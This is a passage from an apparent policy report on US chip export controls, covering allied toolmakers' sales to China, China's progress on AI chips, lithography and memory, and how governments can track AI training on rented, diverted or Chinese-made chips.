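Stockpiling probably explains much of the rest. The rise in equipment exports was small at first and grew after about eight months. By then Chinese buyers had reason to expect that the Netherlands and Japan would adopt their own controls, as both did during 2023. Bonnet and colleagues think that Chinese manufacturers were hedging against further restrictions. According to Allen's CSIS study, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less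 because they were struggling to "digest" their purchases. Many of the machines had probably not yet been installed.

Japan's five largest chip toolmakers sold 10 percent less to China in the financial year ending in March 2026, the first such decline, according to *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The article relayed a Nikkei Asia report that attributed the fall to Beijing's promotion of Chinese toolmakers. An end to stockpiling would also have reduced sales, so the decline alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

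Another limit of the customs data is that they record where a machine was shipped from, not which company made it. American toolmakers have large factories in Singapore, and KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* describes Chinese companies buying American machines through the region. Some of Singapore's 94 percent increase may therefore be American companies' own sales, which would make the shift to foreign competitors look larger than it was. Equipment exports from the non-American suppliers to Southeast Asia also rose, by roughly half as much as those to China. Some of the machines sent to Southeast Asia may have gone on to China, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

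The customs codes are also too broad to separate a restricted machine from an older one that any Chinese plant may buy. A VoxEU column warns that even nine- or ten-digit codes may be too coarse to show the effect of controls, and Bonnet and colleagues used six-digit codes. Fortune (2023) reported that Tokyo Electron and other Japanese toolmakers were seeing Chinese interest in older equipment. Much of the increase may have been in machines that neither the American nor the Japanese government wanted to block.

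The study also wrongly dates the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and the listing of about 140 companies to November 2023. BIS introduced both in December 2024, after the study's data end. This shouldn't affect the export figures much, but it weakens the study's explanation of why equipment exports rose by 74 percent after the November 2023 round and only 28 percent after the October 2022 one, since the 2023 round was less sweeping than the study describes.

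None of these figures can show whether firms have redesigned their products to avoid American parts. A lithography machine has the same customs code with or without American parts, and its price does not indicate where the parts came from. If ASML sells more machines of its existing design, its American suppliers sell more parts too. Redesign is also an unlikely cause of the surge because eight months is very little time to replace components in a complex machine, test the result and persuade a chip plant to trust it.

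### Lost sales in the United States and Japan

American suppliers lost business when BIS restricted their Chinese customers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its lists. In the 20 days after news of a listing, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict. The affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value in total, which reflects investors' expectations rather than lost sales. Their revenue, profitability, bank credit and employment also fell.

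The companies also pulled back from China more than the law required. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post by the same researchers on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers, including customers BIS had not listed, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Over the next three years, the suppliers found no new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for this. The listed Chinese firms turned to Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls did not affect.

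This is evidence of backfill from the buyers' side. It doesn't show that customers in Europe, Japan or South Korea stopped buying American products, because a company can fail to win new customers in allied countries without losing its existing ones. The affected companies' capital spending also held steady, so they may have regarded the damage as temporary.

In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, Marco Macchiavelli, one of the researchers, nonetheless calls the controls "a self-inflicted wound" for American leverage over China, although he concedes that there is "little to no empirical evidence" on how much they speed up Chinese substitution. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply in the same debate that a company's position relative to its competitors matters more than its lost sales. They worry most about foreign firms taking the business that American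 firms give up. On that view, the actions of allied toolmakers matter more than the $130 billion.

Japanese exporters did not simply take over American sales, however. *Supply Chain Decoupling* (Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura, 2024) found no clear break in East Asian machinery trade as a whole, but it found that some American controls affected Japanese exports to China in particular product groups. In an early estimate from this work, *East Asian Economies Resist Decoupling* (Kimura, 2023) found that Japanese exports to China fell by 3.3 percent after the August 2020 Huawei rule, measured against 2019 trade, with the clearest losses in parts that contain many chips.

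These losses are compatible with the surge in Japanese equipment exports. Tokyo Electron may gain when Applied Materials has to stop selling, because a Japanese etching machine can replace an American one. Japanese phone components, however, are used alongside the advanced processor that Huawei lost in 2020 and can't replace it. Without the processor, Huawei built fewer devices and needed fewer Japanese components.

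Hayakawa and Ito's *The ripple beyond borders* compares 17 major Japanese suppliers to Huawei with similar Japanese firms from 2016 to 2021. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020. Those that did the most research were still selling less to unaffiliated Chinese companies in 2021, perhaps because specialised parts take longer to adapt for another customer. Yet the suppliers' total sales held steady or rose, and they sent more goods to their own subsidiaries outside China.

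A broader study, *The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior* (Jinji, Ito and Matsuura, 2025), used Japanese customs records to trace sales to Chinese firms that BIS had listed by the end of 2022. It found that Japanese companies sold significantly less to the listed firms and more to other Chinese firms. Changing customers is usually much cheaper than changing what goes into a product. The shift suggests that the Entity List constrained Japanese companies, but gives no sign that they were trying to escape it by removing American technology.

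### The search for a machine without American technology

ASML is the most obvious company to examine for redesign, since it had a clear legal reason to limit the American content of its machines. Bits&Chips (2023) reported that the machines had stayed outside the American rules because their American content was below the 25 percent de minimis limit. There is no good public evidence that ASML replaced American parts to stay below the limit, and it may have been below it simply because most of its suppliers are European.

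BIS then lowered the limit on American content to zero for certain lithography machines in 2023. Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* had noted that the US government could regulate ASML directly because its machines include American parts. To avoid the new limit, ASML would have had to replace all the American parts in those machines rather than just some, including components that only American firms make.

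After the United States acted against Huawei, a Tokyo Electron executive said the company would not supply blacklisted Chinese customers, even though American law did not require it to refuse them, according to Reuters' *Top Japanese chip gear firm to honor U.S. blacklist of Chinese firms*. Its sales to restricted customers later grew, which suggests that this policy either did not last or did not cover all of them. The company did not need a machine without American technology in either period, because it could give up the sale or, where the rules allowed, sell its existing machines.

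CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that if the United States had continued alone, the prospect of a monopoly in China could have made it worthwhile for Dutch and Japanese companies to develop replacements for American products. With their help, China might have recovered from the controls in a year or two instead of decades. The Dutch and Japanese governments then adopted their own controls, which made the Chinese market less attractive. The lack of new product lines is therefore weak evidence about how firms would respond to unilateral American rules.

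The allied exemptions of December 2024 further reduced the incentive to remove American parts. Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* explains that the United States exempted the Netherlands because it expected the Dutch to adopt similar rules. A Dutch toolmaker could therefore spend heavily on removing American parts and still have the sale banned by its own government.

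South Korean toolmakers had more reason to redesign because South Korea was not on the list of exempt countries. If allied firms are quietly replacing American components, it is probably happening there or among small suppliers that sell a few simple machines to China, though there is little public evidence either way. Samsung and SK Hynix face a much harder task than the toolmakers, because they would have to replace the American equipment on whole production lines to take their memory chips out of reach of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

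No well-known chip or chipmaking tool from an allied country has been built to avoid American export controls, as Alcatel's "ITAR-free" satellite was. The Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains*, written after the October 2022 controls, cited the satellite case and concluded that no country could then make chips or equipment entirely free of American technology. It added that the "short run" in this industry lasts only a few years. Such a product could exist without much publicity, because advertising it would invite attention from BIS. It would also be hard to guarantee that the product fell outside those controls, as Thales Alenia Space found with its satellites.

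American officials and legislators may yet give allied firms a stronger reason to move away from American technology. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, recommends a much wider ban on equipment sales to China, covering tools for older chips as well as advanced ones. If allies don't adopt the ban, the committee wants the United States to impose it on their companies through the FDPR. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has also threatened unilateral action against allies that don't tighten their rules, according to Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*. Tools for older chips make up much of what allied companies sell in China, so banning them would put far more revenue at risk than the present rules do.

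### The industry's 2020 warning

American chip companies predicted in 2020 that foreign buyers would leave them. *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2020), which the trade association sent to BIS two months after the first Huawei rule, accepted that alternatives to American tools and design software would be hard to find at first. But it argued that foreign chipmakers would in the long run buy existing substitutes and pay to develop new ones, which would fund the research of America's competitors.

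SIA also cited a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast that overly broad restrictions would cut American chip companies' revenue by 37 percent and their market share by "18 percent". SEMI, a trade group for equipment suppliers, said that more than $21 billion in American equipment sales to foreign factories could be affected, Asia Times reported.

So far, American firms have not lost market share on anything like the scale BCG forecast. In 2022 CSET found that most American toolmakers had seen only a limited effect on their business. In later comments on the October 2022 controls, SIA (2024) said American firms still had nearly half of world sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, and an even higher share of critical design tools. If BCG meant 18 percentage points, the American share should have dropped to around 30 percent.

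But the comparison isn't a fair test of the forecast. BCG was describing broad restrictions, and SIA used BCG's numbers to argue against proposals that BIS had decided not to adopt. The later comments give export figures only for 2021, so the market share they cite may also predate the October 2022 controls. Since then, demand for AI chips and Chinese stockpiling of tools have raised American sales, which could have hidden losses elsewhere.

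SIA was more accurate about Huawei. It warned that the May 2020 rule would help American companies' foreign competitors, because Huawei could still buy standard chips from them. BIS closed that gap in August. This addressed SIA's complaint about unequal treatment, although its members had instead wanted licences to sell more to Huawei. The change also gave foreign factories another reason to avoid American tools, which was SIA's other worry.

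A better test of the long-run warning would be whether TSMC, Samsung and European chipmakers are choosing fewer American tools for plants outside China. Overall market share can't show this because it includes sales to China, where some plants can't legally buy American machines. Bonnet and colleagues report that the American share of Chinese equipment imports fell in 2023 and 2024, but that is weak evidence about the choices of plants in Taiwan, which can still buy American machines.

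### European money for European chips

European governments want to depend less on foreign technology, an aim officials call technological sovereignty, but their main chip policy predates the broad American controls. The European Commission proposed the European Chips Act in February 2022, after chip shortages during the pandemic had halted car production. The Act came into force in 2023 and set a target of raising the EU's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030.

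Germany's chip subsidies are aimed more at where factories are built than at whose technology they use. Germany offered large subsidies to TSMC for a plant in Dresden and to Intel for one in Magdeburg, which Intel cancelled in 2025. The offer to Intel, an American company, suggests that Germany was not trying to avoid American technology. The Dresden plant will almost certainly use American machines as well, which would leave its chips within reach of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

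Europe's AI plans depend on American suppliers even more directly. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Public money has also supported a European processor for part of the machine, Rhea1, from the French company SiPearl. But Rhea1 uses processor cores from the British company Arm, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Designing a processor in Europe gives Europeans more say over what it does, but its production still depends on American equipment.

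American export rules became a direct grievance in Europe in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have given ten EU members almost unrestricted access to advanced chips while limiting purchases by the other seventeen. The European Commission objected publicly, and BIS abandoned the rule four months later. The episode showed European governments that American controls could restrict Europe's chip purchases as well as its companies' sales in China.

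BIS had put Wingtech, the Chinese parent company of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia at the end of that month, citing serious management failings rather than American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers feared shortages. Europeans could reasonably conclude that they depended too much on both China and the United States.

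Other disputes with Washington probably matter more than the chip controls to the recent push for sovereignty. Tariffs, President Trump's claims to Greenland and American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court raised concern that the United States might cut off services Europeans use every day. That concern is greatest for cloud computing and office software, and it would remain even if BIS repealed every chip control. Bonnet and colleagues, who work for the Commission but don't speak for it, recommend closer coordination among allies to address the controls' side effects and don't propose replacing American tools.

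## How far can China make and use AI chips without American technology?

Chinese companies now run many of their AI models on Huawei's Ascend processors, and a few have trained large models on Chinese-designed chips from the start. But those chips still depend on foreign technology at nearly every stage of production. Huawei probably designs them with American software, SMIC prints their circuits on Dutch machines, and many of the Ascends in use contain dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and an AI chip usually combines several.)

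### Design software

Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, had 74 percent of the world market for chip design software in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). Huawei and Chinese software companies built substitutes for simpler chips, those made with 14-nanometre or older processes, and finished validating them in 2023, TrendForce reports. A smaller nanometre figure means a newer generation of process, which fits more transistors in the same area. Ascend chips use 7-nanometre-class processes, which the Chinese tools don't cover. This fits BIS's warning that Huawei had probably used American software.

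China's share of the chip design software market rose from 0.9 percent in 2018 to 5.3 percent in 2024, according to DigitalToday's *China's EDA industry joins Huawei's Tau Scaling 3D chip push*, but the three listed Chinese suppliers together earned only about $308 million in 2025. They hope to gain from Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuits, which needs new design tools. The analysts quoted in Cao's *China's chip software firms back Huawei's new scaling law* still expect them to find it hard to catch up with American suppliers.

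### Lithography and other equipment

Chinese toolmakers held 35 percent of their home market in 2025, but their share varied a lot by type of machine. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts it above 40 percent for etching and deposition, at 25 percent for measurement and at 18 percent for lithography. Most of the Chinese lithography machines were for older chips or for packaging.

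Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, overtook America's KLA in 2025 to become the world's fifth-largest by sales. But sales to a protected home market don't prove that its machines are as good as its foreign rivals'. IAPS judges that China has matched foreign equipment only in simpler work such as packaging and testing. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC jointly asked the government to consolidate the Chinese tool industry, which gave them some reason to emphasize its weaknesses. They called it "small, fragmented, and weak".

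SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML's immersion machines, a type of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine that prints finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Chinese plants keep some older ASML machines running with third-party engineers and grey-market parts. A Chinese alternative is now in early production. Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026) that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna was building it, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. By comparison, ASML ships around 130 immersion machines a year.

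The first Aishengna lithography machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing. They can reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres through repeated exposures, but nobody has published how fast or how accurately they work. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype to a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. According to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*, most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan. The machines could therefore end SMIC's dependence on ASML but leave it exposed to Japanese export controls.

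Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is much further off. A prototype in Shenzhen produces EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. A separate team in Harbin has built a light source of about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines use about 600. The Chinese government wants working chips from an EUV machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

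### Fabrication at SMIC

N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI, which expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that N+3 matches the density of N6, an older TSMC process, by printing the finest layers in several passes.

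The extra passes take up machine time and create more chances for defects. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

There is some disagreement about whether N+3 can make AI chips economically. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that the process would yield too few good dies for data-centre chips, which are much larger. Larger dies are more likely to fail because defects are scattered across the wafer and a single one can ruin a die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, but at the same defect rate only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre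 dies would. By the same formula, about 18 percent would work at 665 square millimetres, the size of the dies in the Ascend 910C, and 35 percent at 400.

Huawei probably chose dies of about 400 square millimetres for its newer Ascend 950 because smaller dies have better yields. The 70 percent figure is an assumption, but any similar figure would also show a large gain from smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), published two months after the first analysis, accepts that small dies joined by advanced packaging could give reasonable yields. The first analysis's verdict may therefore not apply to the Ascend 950.

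SMIC probably has enough capacity for the dies Huawei needs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them in its baseline scenario. It forecast that memory would run short first.

### Memory and packaging

TechInsights also took apart several Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025. It found TSMC dies and an older type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Epoch AI says Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before BIS restricted it that December.

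Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends this year, using several kinds of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC |
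| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

By this estimate, a third of the year's Ascend chips contain foreign HBM and about a sixth contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. TrendForce notes that Huawei has not disclosed who makes the memory for the 950 series. Chinese buyers typically pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market.

The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, relaying a South Korean report, says CXMT was still testing HBM3, the generation the 950DT needs, and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026) reported a plan to start production by the end of the year. If the more pessimistic report is right, Huawei will finish many of those 240,000 chips late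 or need more smuggled memory.

China is stronger in packaging, because foreign chip companies outsourced this work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. But the packaging machines are often still foreign. Huawei's stacking plan depends on copper-to-copper bonding between two layers of silicon, and the leading suppliers of the bonding machines are EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands. American controls mostly don't cover those machines. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

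### Output and quality compared with Nvidia

Every estimate for 2026 shows Chinese AI chip output as small next to American output, though the estimates measure slightly different things. Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compare Huawei with Nvidia. IAPS compares all AI chips made in China with the output of all American companies.

| Estimate for 2026 | What it compares | Chinese output as a share |
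|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei, with all its sources of memory, and Nvidia | Just under 4% (at most 6%) |
| Epoch AI | Huawei, with Chinese HBM only, and Nvidia | About 0.5% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Huawei, on aggressive assumptions, and Nvidia | 4% |
| IAPS | Chinese-made chips and those of all US firms | 1–2% |

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting each into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, so Huawei's total is about 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar share by assuming that Huawei would make two million chips. For 2025, it assumed 800,000, which it described as double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI has since estimated the same number for that year, so the council's assumptions may have been less generous to Huawei than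 it thought.

The council and IAPS both support the controls, but Huawei's own statements also point to a shortage. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that production could not meet demand even within China, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). At the same event, Huawei said it would release its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, three quarters early. Peddie (2026) calls the remark about supply a "candid admission" in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

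Huawei's best Ascend chip of 2026, the 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but moves data to and from memory about as fast. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times faster than the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei make more AI chips, but not enough to match Nvidia. Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei will make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach 11 percent. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects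 Nvidia to make in 2028. Even so, a few hundred thousand good chips can train a very capable model if one developer has them all.

### Making do with weaker chips

Huawei designs around the controls mainly by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips over a fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 processors. A larger system due in late 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192. An Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion, so matching the arithmetic of one Nvidia rack takes 486 Ascends. A full SuperPoD would match about 17 racks.

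Those totals overstate what a user gets, because chips often wait for data from other chips. Inside Nvidia's rack, every processor can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so it groups 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Data going between distant chips shares links that may be congested. A system like this works well if the software can keep most traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well its software does this. In September, it cut the planned size of this system's successor from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts cited by SETN blame on shortages of production capacity and HBM.

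Huawei plans to improve the chips themselves mostly through packaging. It promises a fourfold gain in performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process will probably increase transistor density by only 20 percent. Huawei would have to get the remaining gain, a factor of about 3.3, mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make it more likely that a defect ruins an expensive product.

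Stacking circuits vertically could raise density without better lithography. Huawei calls its version LogicFolding and is starting with phone processors, which are small and run cool. It reports a 54 percent gain in density from the first stacked processor. Large AI dies are much harder to stack because both layers have to work and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone stacks would work, compared with about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits.

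Chinese developers also design models that need less computation. Many use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model is active for each token, or piece of text. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 35 trillion tokens. About 48 billion of the parameters are active at a time, so training took roughly 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 1.0 × 10^25, operations. With every parameter active, it would have taken 3.4 × 10^26. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, designed its M4 model to use only about 0.2 percent of the data when relating parts of a text to each other.

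Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests, plausibly, that China's chip shortage prompted many of these efficiency gains. The gains let China do more with each chip, but they do little to close the gap with American developers, who can use the same methods on faster chips. Chinese companies make this easier by publishing so many of their models.

### Software for Ascend chips

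Nvidia's customers program its chips with CUDA, software that most AI developers know. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

CANN has improved since then. Huawei has made much of the code public, and the Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming. Huawei also wrote a plug-in that lets Ascend chips work with vLLM, a popular program for running models. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a Global Times article, describes another system, FlagOS, that supports 35 AI chips from 21 makers and can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. Software is easier to replace than a lithography machine because developers can keep improving it without importing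 anything. Each Chinese company that moves to Ascend also finds faults for Huawei to fix.

### Running, post-training and pre-training models

How well a Chinese chip can replace an Nvidia one depends on the task. *Pre-training*, which builds a model from huge amounts of data, needs the most computation. *Inference* is running the finished model for users. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that matching one Nvidia B300-class chip takes three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips at inference and eight to ten at frontier pre-training. Inference depends more on moving data through memory, where the Ascend is less far behind. Pre-training needs more arithmetic and requires constant exchange of updates across the whole cluster.

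Chinese chips are already widely used for commercial inference. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's current users. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's operating data showed one Ascend earning about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices.

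Post-training on Chinese chips is newer. In June 2026 a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutes said it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters instead of a small subset. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) relies on a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which had an interest in good news. The post shows that the work was possible, but gives no comparison with how long it would have taken on Nvidia chips.

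The largest known example of pre-training on Chinese chips is Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on about 50,000 Chinese accelerators and never had to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds the claim technically feasible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, although Meituan hasn't disclosed how long it took or how efficiently the chips worked. Independent tests place LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and well below the best models.

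Other developers have reported smaller training runs. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trained its 285-billion-parameter Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and livestreamed the cluster's status for three days in November. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, says it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

These models are good evidence that Chinese companies can coordinate thousands of Chinese-designed chips, but weaker evidence that China could have made the chips alone. The 910Cs that TechInsights took apart contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so China Telecom's may contain them too. Meituan didn't name its chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham infers they were probably similar to the older Ascend 910B.

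As of June 2026, none of China's leading models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026). But DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

The plan looks feasible in theory. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to pre-train a model like Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model that may have needed about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days because nobody knows how often such a cluster would fail. At the speed implied by the 49-day estimate, the cluster would take about 200 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked American reporting rule.

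Getting the chips may be harder than using them. Fifty thousand 950DTs is nearly a sixth of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and dozens of other companies want them. The final training run may also account for a fifth or less of the computation a developer uses, because the developer first has to test designs and train smaller versions. DeepSeek would need priority access to a large cluster for many months.

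When MiniMax released M4 in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. By his account, the team had made the model 55 times more efficient in two months by redesigning everything from the model to the hardware. He was promoting a stronger version due soon, but founders rarely criticize their own new products without reason. Several Chinese companies can now train a large model on Chinese chips, but they can't get enough of those chips to train the models they want.

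### Beijing's orders to buy Chinese

The Chinese government is pushing companies to buy domestic chips and tools, regardless of what started the effort or what the US government does next. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. The earlier target was 30 percent.

Only Chinese tools count toward the rule's 50 percent, so buying Japanese or Dutch machines instead of American ones does not help a plant meet it. The rule gives Aishengna buyers for its lithography machines before anyone has shown that the machines work well. But a plant can reach 50 percent by buying Chinese etching and cleaning machines and still order all its lithography machines from ASML, so the rule does most to increase purchases of the kinds of tools that China already makes well.

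The Chinese government has also steered data centres towards Chinese AI chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen below 60 percent by the end of 2025, while Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors, according to *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (Tom's Hardware). In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "dropped to zero" in China. Even shipments of the H200, which is much better for training than any of Huawei's Ascend chips, stalled as the government discouraged purchases. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

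These orders help Chinese suppliers at the expense of their customers, at least for now. Huawei can't meet current demand, so a developer that turns down an H200 may get nothing in its place. Purchasing rules can also slow the suppliers. Huawei needs CXMT's HBM more than any other component, and TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) lists the requirement to use Chinese equipment among the reasons for the delay in mass-producing it.

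## What can governments see of AI training on rented, diverted or Chinese-made chips?

Chinese developers who can't get enough Huawei chips also train models on American ones. They bought some of these legally, rent many more in other countries and get others from smugglers. A government with access to sales records can learn how many chips a company sold and who first bought them. To find out who trained which models on them, it also needs the chip operators' customer and usage records.

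| Chips | Who holds sales records | Who holds customer and usage records | Who can demand them | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, in American or allied clouds | Chip designer and server maker | Cloud company | The US or allied host government | Company filings, permits, power use, satellite images |
| American, rented abroad by Chinese firms | Chip designer and server maker | Data centre operator | The host government, and the US through export licences | The same, plus press reports of large deals |
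| American, diverted to China | Seller, but only up to the diversion | Chinese user | The Chinese government | Gaps in trade data, procurement notices, court cases |
| Chinese, in China | Huawei and other Chinese designers | Chinese user or cloud company | The Chinese government | Company filings, chip teardowns, power use, satellite images |

The last row also applies to American chips that Chinese companies bought legally, except that American sellers have records of the sales. In every case, governments can learn something about the training afterward from published papers and released models.

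### Records at cloud companies

A cloud company usually knows more about its customers' training than any government does. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that the company can monitor and limit each customer's computing power through ordinary billing alone. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, but are technically able to.

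The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect data from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. That helps an agency that already has a target, but it doesn't produce a list of Chinese customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check who their customers were. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, was still calling for such a rule when it came out. ChinaTalk had asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

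It is easier to find out who owns the chips than what they are used for. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI combines statements like this with analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending to work out roughly how many chips each customer has. These disclosures and estimates don't show what the owners or their customers do with the chips.

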